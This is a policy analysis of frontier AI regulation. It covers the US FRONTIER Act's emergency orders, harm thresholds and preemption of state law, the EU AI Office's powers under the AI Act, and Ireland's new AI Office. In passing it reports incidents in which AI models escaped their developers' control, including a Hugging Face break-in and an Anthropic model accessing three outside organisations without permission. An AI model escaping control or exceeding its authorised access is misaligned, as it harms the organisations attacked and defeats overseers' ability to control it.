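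Using outside assessors brings in experts whom the government might struggle to hire, but a company that picks and pays its own assessor has some influence over it, a problem also seen in aviation. The bill tries to limit this influence with conflict-of-interest rules, and the Commerce Department could revoke an assessor's licence. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the assessors are independent of the industry. However, assessors would be immune from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless assessor would be at more risk of losing its licence than of being successfully sued by victims.

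The bill does not clearly require companies to follow the assessor's corrective recommendations. It sets fines for withholding information or failing to respond, but none specifically for declining to make a recommended change. The department could specify by rule when corrective action is mandatory. Government testers would have no right to obtain the model themselves, although officials could order a new outside assessment at any time.

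### An under secretary without an office

The bill gives most of the routine work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, license the assessors and receive incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The post suggests an innocent explanation, which is that the June draft gave these duties to the director of CAISI, the department's existing testing centre, whom the secretary would also have appointed.

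Trahan's November revision would instead put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge. Senators could ask nominees how they understood the threshold for stopping a model, and could reject someone with close ties to a developer. Confirmation would offer little protection afterwards, because a president can generally dismiss an assistant secretary at will.

Confirmation of the under secretary also matters less than it seems under the July text, because the secretary would decide whether to stop a model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. The strongest power would therefore belong to a member of the president's cabinet, as it would under the Lieu–Moran bill. A company with friends in the White House might then expect gentler treatment than its rivals.

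The July bill's funding is another weakness. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The July bill does not mention CAISI and authorises no money for the new under secretary. It lets the department collect fees from large developers, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Unless Congress funded the rest in a separate budget law, the under secretary would have to license assessors and write technical rules with whatever staff the department could spare.

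### How an emergency order would work

1. **Preliminary decision.** The secretary concludes that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It can cover development and internal use as well as release.
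3. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing before the department, which must decide within 30 days. Officials have to show the developer the information they relied on.
4. **Final order.** The secretary can then suspend the model for 90 days, with written findings, and renew the suspension after making new findings on current facts.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The suspension stays in force unless the judge pauses it.

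Courts could not review a provisional order by itself unless the developer claimed the law was unconstitutional. A company might therefore lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order before it reached a judge. This limit on review was evidently meant to prevent greater harm during litigation.

Even so, this would give a developer far more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the episode made federal legislation urgent whether or not the decision was wise. The FRONTIER Act would address that concern by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an action that bypassed the procedure. But officials could avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as preventing foreign companies from copying a model, and a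 judge would then have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking the reporting rules would cost up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's June framework would instead link penalties to a company's global revenue, which would keep them large enough to matter to the largest firms, and raise them for repeated violations.

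### The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
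- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's draft bill reportedly allows the government to intervene only when there is a prospect of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same two figures.

The government can act before anyone dies, because the threshold concerns predicted harm. The bill also defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending". On a natural reading, officials would have to show that a serious risk exists now, not that an attack is days away. A developer would argue that Congress meant something stricter, and no court has settled the point.

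A high threshold restrains officials who might misuse the power. Almost any capable model can help somebody commit fraud or break into a computer, so a threshold of "serious harm" would let a commerce secretary choose which company to punish. Under the bill, the secretary would have to explain in writing how a particular model could injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, and a judge could eventually find the explanation inadequate. The June export controls show why this restraint is worth having. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly argues that the undefined triggers in current shutdown proposals could leave companies exposed.

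The figures are less precise than they look, however. Testers can measure whether a model completes an attack on a simulated network, but not how many people would die if criminals had the model. That depends on who the criminals are, what they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Two honest experts could see the same test result and give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. If officials wait for a reliable estimate, they will probably not have one until a real attack, when an order would come too late for its victims.

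The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up through many moderate losses, which is how cybercrime usually does its damage. If criminals used a model for 300 unrelated break-ins that cost $5 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but each break-in would fall far below the threshold.

*Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the bill lets the government see much more than it can act on. A model's escape from its developer's control would be a critical safety incident even if it hurt nobody, so the developer would have to report it within 72 hours. July's Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. But the report alone would not allow the secretary to order anything, and it might show only that the next escape could be worse.

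Developers would also help apply the threshold. Each would choose the capability levels that made a model potentially catastrophic, subject to the department's minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The outside assessor would then judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure diseases or make its customers a lot of money could argue that a higher risk was acceptable, and it would have the best information about those benefits. Anthropic's role in drafting legislation adds to the concern about developers' influence, though its staff know a great deal about the risks and other companies lobby too.

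In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask that the government, rather than the companies, set mandatory safety standards. The hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would meet this demand more fully than the FRONTIER Act. A model that could attack a hardened network would need the safeguards for its level, without officials having to predict a number of deaths. But the agencies would need to agree on the levels within six months, and a cautious agency could place too many models in the strictest level.

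A high threshold is easier to defend for an order that halts a model entirely than for milder measures. An official with good evidence of a smaller danger should be able to require a specific fix, such as stronger safeguards against hacking requests. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly authorize such an order. Its sponsors could add this power, with a lower threshold and quick court review, and keep the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for suspensions.

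### What would happen to state law

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, has caused more argument than any other part of these bills because the states already regulate frontier developers and Congress does not.

California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office cannot fine anyone, but the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, S.B. 315, shortly before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An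 FAQ from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes all three as leading safety laws that the draft would "federalize".

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. These are the main subjects of the California and New York laws, so federal law would largely replace them. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such duties, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing laws as well, although the word "new" leaves some doubt.

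States would keep their laws on how people use AI, child protection and state purchasing. They might also keep the power to halt a dangerous model, since none of the three preempted areas includes stop orders. This could soon matter, because California published recommendations on 18 November for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdowns.

State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could choose to receive the federal incident reports and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This might give them stronger enforcement power than they have now. But the US attorney general could take over by filing a federal case over the same violations, which would suspend the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and pursue it slowly. The offices in California and New York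 that now specialise in these reports would have no part in the federal scheme unless their attorneys general shared the work with them.

The sponsors want developers to face one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A single federal report would be easier than three state reports with different deadlines, but the saving is modest for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, and the three states' rules are already similar.

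A more serious problem is that the bill would displace state law as soon as it passed, while the department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system and large developers would have at least a year to publish safety frameworks. For several months, a developer might have no working duty to report an incident to anyone. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would fix the problem without changing the rest of the bill.

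Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a safety incident confidentially, but it does not protect employees who are fired for doing so and has no similar channel for reporting other violations. California protects some employees who raise such concerns, and that protection would probably survive because it lies outside the three areas.

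The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for the same thing. Developers would have to follow stricter rules in some states, but a weak or unenforced federal law would do less harm because states could still act. The Lieu–Moran bill concerns federal shutdowns rather than routine reporting, so it overlaps much less with the three state laws.

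### Whether Congress could oversee the regulator

The FRONTIER Act would give Congress far more information than it received about the June export controls. The secretary would have to send four committees a copy of each emergency order within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. Every six months, the committees would receive a report on the secretary's use of the power. From 2028, Congress would also get a yearly account of safety incidents, which would show whether they were increasing but would not name the companies involved.

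Congress would need people who could understand the information a regulator sent it. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now relies heavily on committee staff and the Government Accountability Office. Responsibility for AI is also spread across committees. The commerce committees handle technology and trade, the judiciary committees handle liability, and other committees oversee the military and the intelligence agencies. A regulator that answers to many committees can spend a lot of time testifying without facing sustained questions from any of them. The Department of Homeland Security had this problem after its creation, when it reported to 88 committees and subcommittees.

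Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee, which the Senate sets up for a particular subject. It could hire technical specialists and follow the same regulator from year to year. The Senate created a similar committee in 1976, the Select Committee on Intelligence, after investigators exposed abuses by the spy agencies. That committee can study classified evidence in private, which would be useful for AI findings too dangerous to publish.

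Leaders of existing committees have objected to creating a new one. Their objections are partly self-interested, since they would lose influence over a subject that attracts enormous public attention. But there are also sound reasons for caution. The existing committees have spent months on AI legislation, and a new committee might delay it while members argued over who should do what. One compromise would be to reserve some seats for members of older committees with related duties, as the Senate does on its intelligence committee. A small committee dealing mainly with one industry could also grow too close to it, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the developers later.

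### The test scenario

The FRONTIER Act would probably treat the developer in the scenario as very large. The developer's turnover is well above the minimum, and the company would count as a developer in US commerce if it sold access to American customers. A licensed assessor would already have access to the company's systems. If the developer cut off the government's testers on day 11, officials could order the assessor to check the disputed finding, but they could not demand the model for their own staff.

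The secretary could delay the release only by arguing that the finding met the threshold. Breaking into one company's network would normally do far less than $1 billion in damage, but an attack that spreads can do much more. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The secretary would have a reasonable case if the testers had shown that the model could find a flaw in widely used software and spread an attack through it. If they had shown only that it could break into networks one at a time, the developer would have the better argument.

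With 20 days left, the secretary would struggle to claim that there was no time to give notice. A provisional order issued on day 20 could last until day 65, and no court could suspend it on ordinary grounds. Unlike the June export controls, it could cover American customers and the developer's internal use. Defying it would cost the developer up to $10 million a day for a single continuing violation, roughly a sixth of its average daily turnover. Executives could also face prison, which they might fear more than the financial penalty.

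The Lieu–Moran bill would send the same dispute to the Department of Homeland Security, where the question would be whether the model could cause catastrophic harm. Under a hazard scale, the developer would have to show it had the safeguards required for a model with that hacking ability, and examiners inside the company might have found the problem well before day 10.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the four congressional committees would learn of a provisional order by day 23. The secretary would not have to publish the order unless it became final. State attorneys general would not receive an incident report, because a test result does not count as an incident. The companies at risk would have no right to a warning.

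## The EU AI Office: legal powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Although it is not a national regulator, it has powers across the EU's 27 member countries that their national authorities lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model from the inside, have it withdrawn from the EU market and fine its developer. By early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information.

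### A department of the Commission

Under Article 88 of the Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot punish developers for breaking those rules. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) sees this as an advantage over EU data protection law, which 27 sets of national authorities enforce unevenly and often slowly.

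The Office is barely a separate body in law. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*. No statute protects its head, budget or findings from the commissioners. It works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who is also responsible for making Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers.

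The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French minister cannot order the Office to spare a French developer. But the commissioners have their own political concerns, including trade with the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The commissioners who would approve a fine against OpenAI would also have to deal with any retaliation.

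### Which models the rules cover, and from when

According to the European Commission, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cyber security. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate other models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists offensive hacking and loss of control among the risks these developers must address.

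The rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the rules took effect into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The extra time matters little for frontier AI, because developers have since replaced most of those models.

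### The powers, article by article

| Article | What it provides | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone supervises model developers | National authorities can ask it to act |
| 89 | The Office monitors developers and takes complaints from companies that build on their models | Complaints must give reasons |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can send the Office a formal alert | A majority of the panel must agree |
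| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | Each request must state its purpose and deadline |
| 92 | The Office can evaluate a model, using outside experts if it wishes | It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| 93 | The Commission can request a fix, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| 94 | Developers have procedural rights | Officials can act before a hearing in urgent cases |
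| 101 | The Commission can fine developers | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The Office may begin with a structured dialogue, a formal discussion in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards. It can also go straight to a request for information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when developers' documents are not enough to show whether they comply with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office doesn't have to request documents before investigating a systemic risk, which would save time in an emergency.

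EU officials can demand much deeper access than the British institute can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Outside experts must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, told the Commission in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft needed "significant improvements", but the final regulation kept the access to weights and code. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations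 and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Article 93 sets out what the European Commission can ask for once it has found a problem. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for a measure that severe. If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

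Measures under Article 93 are called "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine, so in practice the article contains both a corrective order and a stop order. The stop order covers the supply of a model to the market, but it leaves a significant gap by not mentioning training or internal deployment, which the FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary suspend.

Before using these powers, the Commission must respect the developer's procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces these rights to the EU's general law on product checks, which requires officials to give reasons and allow the company at least ten working days to respond before they act, unless the matter is too urgent. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted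 case file, but its own employees see a redacted version. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### The size of a fine

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For the developer in the test scenario, with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

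The same maximum fine applies to breaking a rule, withholding documents, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. So a developer can't lower the maximum by refusing officials access to a model it expects to fail their tests.

A fine of €600 million would equal about 11 days of this developer's turnover. That is a serious loss, but a company competing closely with its rivals might accept it to launch on time. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which grow each day until a company complies, but it does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them on model developers.

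### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave the Office responsibility for many products as well as models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The Office now has sole charge of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for some sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and they can ask the Office to investigate a product in its charge. The Office has four months to say whether it will.

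The Office has stronger powers over these products than over the models inside them. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Office can charge the company for the cost of enforcement and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the scenario's developer. It must also publish its decisions against companies, including any penalties.

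These powers enforce the rules for AI products, such as the bans on manipulative systems and the duty to label deepfakes. The duty to reduce a model's systemic risks falls under the older articles, which do not provide for inspections. Inspectors could therefore search a developer's Dublin office for evidence about how its chatbot treats users, but not for evidence that the model can attack company networks. Extending inspections to models would be an obvious improvement.

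### The record since August 2026

The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. Its known steps towards enforcement are these:

- On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. She did not name the recipients.
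- On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the full statement). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, but he announced no action.
- By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other case, an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The Office had found the documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
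- On 5 December Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. The Chinese news outlet was relaying a state broadcaster's account of an American report, so the plan is far from certain.

The Office started cautiously, titling its August letters "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a developer that ignores one can expect a second request before it risks a fine. The caution is deliberate, as the European Commission calls its private talks with developers, or technical compliance dialogues, the "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where those talks are not enough. As with the British institute's private findings, outsiders can't tell whether a developer changed anything as a result.

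Christoph compares the Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. That was two years after the case began, and an AI model can become obsolete less than two years after launch.

### Whether the Act covers an escaped research model

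The October requests raise the legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible argument, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission could reply that developers must control systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. The Commission's case would be easier to make if a model already on sale took part in the break-in. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent.

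If the companies are right, the Office can regulate what a developer sells but has little power over its most dangerous experiments. Legislators could remove the doubt by extending the duties on security and incident reporting to unreleased models. But they have only just finished amending the Act and have little desire to reopen it.

### Oversight by Parliament, scientists and courts

Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission and summon Virkkunen to committee hearings. Two committees also run a joint group that monitors how the Commission applies the Act. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Parliament has little direct control over the Office. It can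 remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote, and is very unlikely to do so over one AI model.

By August 2028 the Commission must report to Parliament and national governments on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. The deadline is useful, but the Commission will be assessing its own department.

The scientific panel, which has 60 experts, offers a more independent check. It can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority, according to EUR-Lex. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but commissioners would struggle to justify ignoring one if the model later caused a disaster.

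Developers usually have two months to challenge a decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An ordinary citizen who thinks the Office has been too lenient would struggle to bring a case, but can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, including refusals to release documents. The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission.

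Confidentiality rules restrict all of these forms of scrutiny. The Commission generally cannot disclose developers' business secrets, and EU law on access to documents has exceptions for investigations and commercial interests. Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate" but, unlike the new rules for AI products, does not require it to publish them. The Office briefs an advisory forum of business and civil society representatives, most recently on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Publishing a short summary of each request, with the developer's name and the subject, would give the public more information without revealing how to misuse a model.

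### Criticism over staffing and industry influence

In July the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The British institute has more technical specialists than those two teams combined. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, wants the Office to concentrate its small enforcement team on the few developers with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

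The Commission has replied by requesting 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and it can hire outside experts for evaluations. These steps help, but the Digital Omnibus also gave the Office many more products to supervise. Under the new law, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget process and no particular sum is guaranteed.

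Critics also say that developers had too much influence on the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while other participants had much less access. The Commission says that 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants. That is a fair answer to the charge that companies wrote the code, but it does not show whose comments changed the text.

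This influence matters because developers benefit from following the code. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, and other companies more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security.

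### The test scenario

If the developer cut off the testers on day 11, the Commission could demand access to the model after the Office had consulted the AI Board. The Commission would set the deadline and could ask for the weights as well as ordinary use of the model. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million.

The Commission could issue an order within the remaining 20 days. If officials told the developer on day 11 that they intended to restrict the model and gave it the usual ten working days to respond, that period would end around day 25, leaving about five days for a decision. In an urgent case, the Commission could act much sooner, because the regulation of July 2026 lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Officials would need evidence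 of a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer had broken the Act.

That initial finding would be the weakest part of the Commission's case, because the model would not yet be on the market and the developer could argue that it had not broken any rule. The developer could also point out that the power to order interim measures appears only in the Commission's procedural regulation, not in the Act's articles on general-purpose models. The Commission would answer that a power to prevent a release is useless unless it applies before the release. No court has considered either argument.

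A developer that defied an interim measure would not face an immediate fine. Even if the Commission issued preliminary findings on day 11, the developer would have at least 21 days to reply, which would run past the release on day 30. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. Officials would therefore be wise to request a restriction under Article 93 as well, because defying a request under that article clearly carries the €600 million penalty.

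The developer could appeal to the EU's General Court, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. The order would cover only the EU market, so the developer could still release the model in Britain or the United States on day 30.

The AI Board would probably hear about the dispute first, which would help the 27 governments prepare their defences. The companies at risk would have no right to a warning, and the Commission would not have to publish its order.

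## Ireland's AI Office: a national body created by statute

The AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann) coordinates the national regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act in Ireland. It came into existence on 31 July 2026 and has its own statute, board and chief executive. Regulators that already oversee banks, medicines, railways and other industries can fine companies and order products off the market, but the Office's statute does not give it either power.

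### What each EU country must set up

The AI Act binds companies directly throughout the EU, but national governments must provide most of its enforcers. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, explains that Article 70 requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI products on the market. Each country also needs at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent organisations that assess some high-risk products before sale. One market surveillance authority must act as the country's single point of contact.

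All these bodies must be independent and have "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The article gives no figure, so a government could underfund them for years before anyone proved it had broken the law.

Four other articles deal with powers and penalties:

- Article 74 lets the authorities demand a provider's documents and training data. They can also demand the source code of a high-risk system if other checks are not enough.
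- Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a human rights commission, obtain documents about high-risk systems. If the documents do not settle the matter, these bodies can ask a market surveillance authority to arrange tests.
- Article 79 covers AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority can give a company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. If the company fails to do so, the authority can ban the system nationally, and the Commission and other countries then have three months to object.
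- Article 99 requires each country to set penalties. The maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. For large companies the higher figure applies.

These powers cover finished AI products and services. The EU AI Office supervises the general-purpose models inside them. Since the Digital Omnibus, it also supervises most products that model developers build on their own models. Suppose a Dublin bank builds a developer's model into software that scores loan applicants. The Central Bank of Ireland could act against the software, but it could not order the developer to retrain the model or stop selling it to others.

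National authorities have little to enforce for now. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). Until then, the authorities mainly enforce bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

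### How the Irish law passed

The Irish government decided in March 2025 to use existing regulators, and it designated them by regulation that July. It was slower to give them powers. Ireland should have had penalties in law by 2 August 2025, but ministers did not publish an outline of the bill until February 2026, or the full text until 19 June. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, was due to begin debating the bill's 139 sections on 24 June, and the president signed the bill on 21 July.

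The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, passed the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026). According to IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments*, the law took effect and the Office was officially established on 31 July. The Office therefore existed in law before the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August, but it is less clear how much work it could do by then. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), a statement issued on 30 July, said only that the government expected the Office to be operational by 2 August. News of its board came on 5 August.

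Two parliamentary committees looked at the plans beforehand. The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its first interim report on 16 December 2025. Its 85 recommendations included measures to "institutionalise AI governing bodies", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The Act creates such a body, but the committee probably had little influence on that decision, because ministers had already promised a lead regulator in March 2025.

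The enterprise committee held hearings on the February outline on four days and invited public comments. Lynch and Davis found that the committee had published no report by 23 June, the day before the scheduled debate. Legislators therefore had no list of the committee's requests to compare with the bill. Lynch and Davis also had to cut back a planned comparison with other EU countries because they were short of time.

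The government proposed the main accountability provisions itself, rather than adding them as concessions to either committee. The February outline, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, already contained both clauses on the chief executive's appearances before committees.

### A coordinator close to its minister

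The Office is a legal person separate from the government, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its main task is to coordinate the sector regulators "to encourage consistent implementation" of the AI Act. It helps them share information and run joint investigations, and it gives them access to technical and legal experts. It also receives complaints, may run sandboxes in which companies test AI products under supervision, and keeps a register of serious incidents. The law does not specify whether the public may read the register.

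The Office must also promote AI innovation, and the department's statement says the Office will "drive AI innovation and adoption". This duty could conflict with enforcement, as it could at the American testing centre. The conflict is milder in Ireland because the Office decides no cases, but a chief executive with a small budget will still have to choose between helping inspectors and helping start-ups.

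The Oireachtas declared the Office independent in its functions, "subject to this Act". The rest of the Act gives the enterprise minister, currently Peter Burke, considerable influence:

- **Board.** The minister appoints all seven members for terms of up to five years. Future members must normally come from a list that the Public Appointments Service recommends, but the minister could choose the first seven freely.
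- **Removal of board members.** The minister can dismiss a member for misbehaviour, incapacity, neglect or a serious conflict of interest, or if dismissal is necessary for "effective and efficient" oversight. The member must receive reasons and at least 30 working days to respond.
- **Chief executive.** The board appoints the chief executive with the minister's consent, although the minister could choose the first one directly. Only the board can remove the chief executive, and it must first ask for the minister's views.
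- **Staff.** The Office needs approval from the enterprise minister and the public expenditure minister for the number, grades and pay of its staff.
- **Money.** The enterprise minister "may advance" a sum each year, again with the other minister's consent. The Act sets no minimum and provides no levy on industry.

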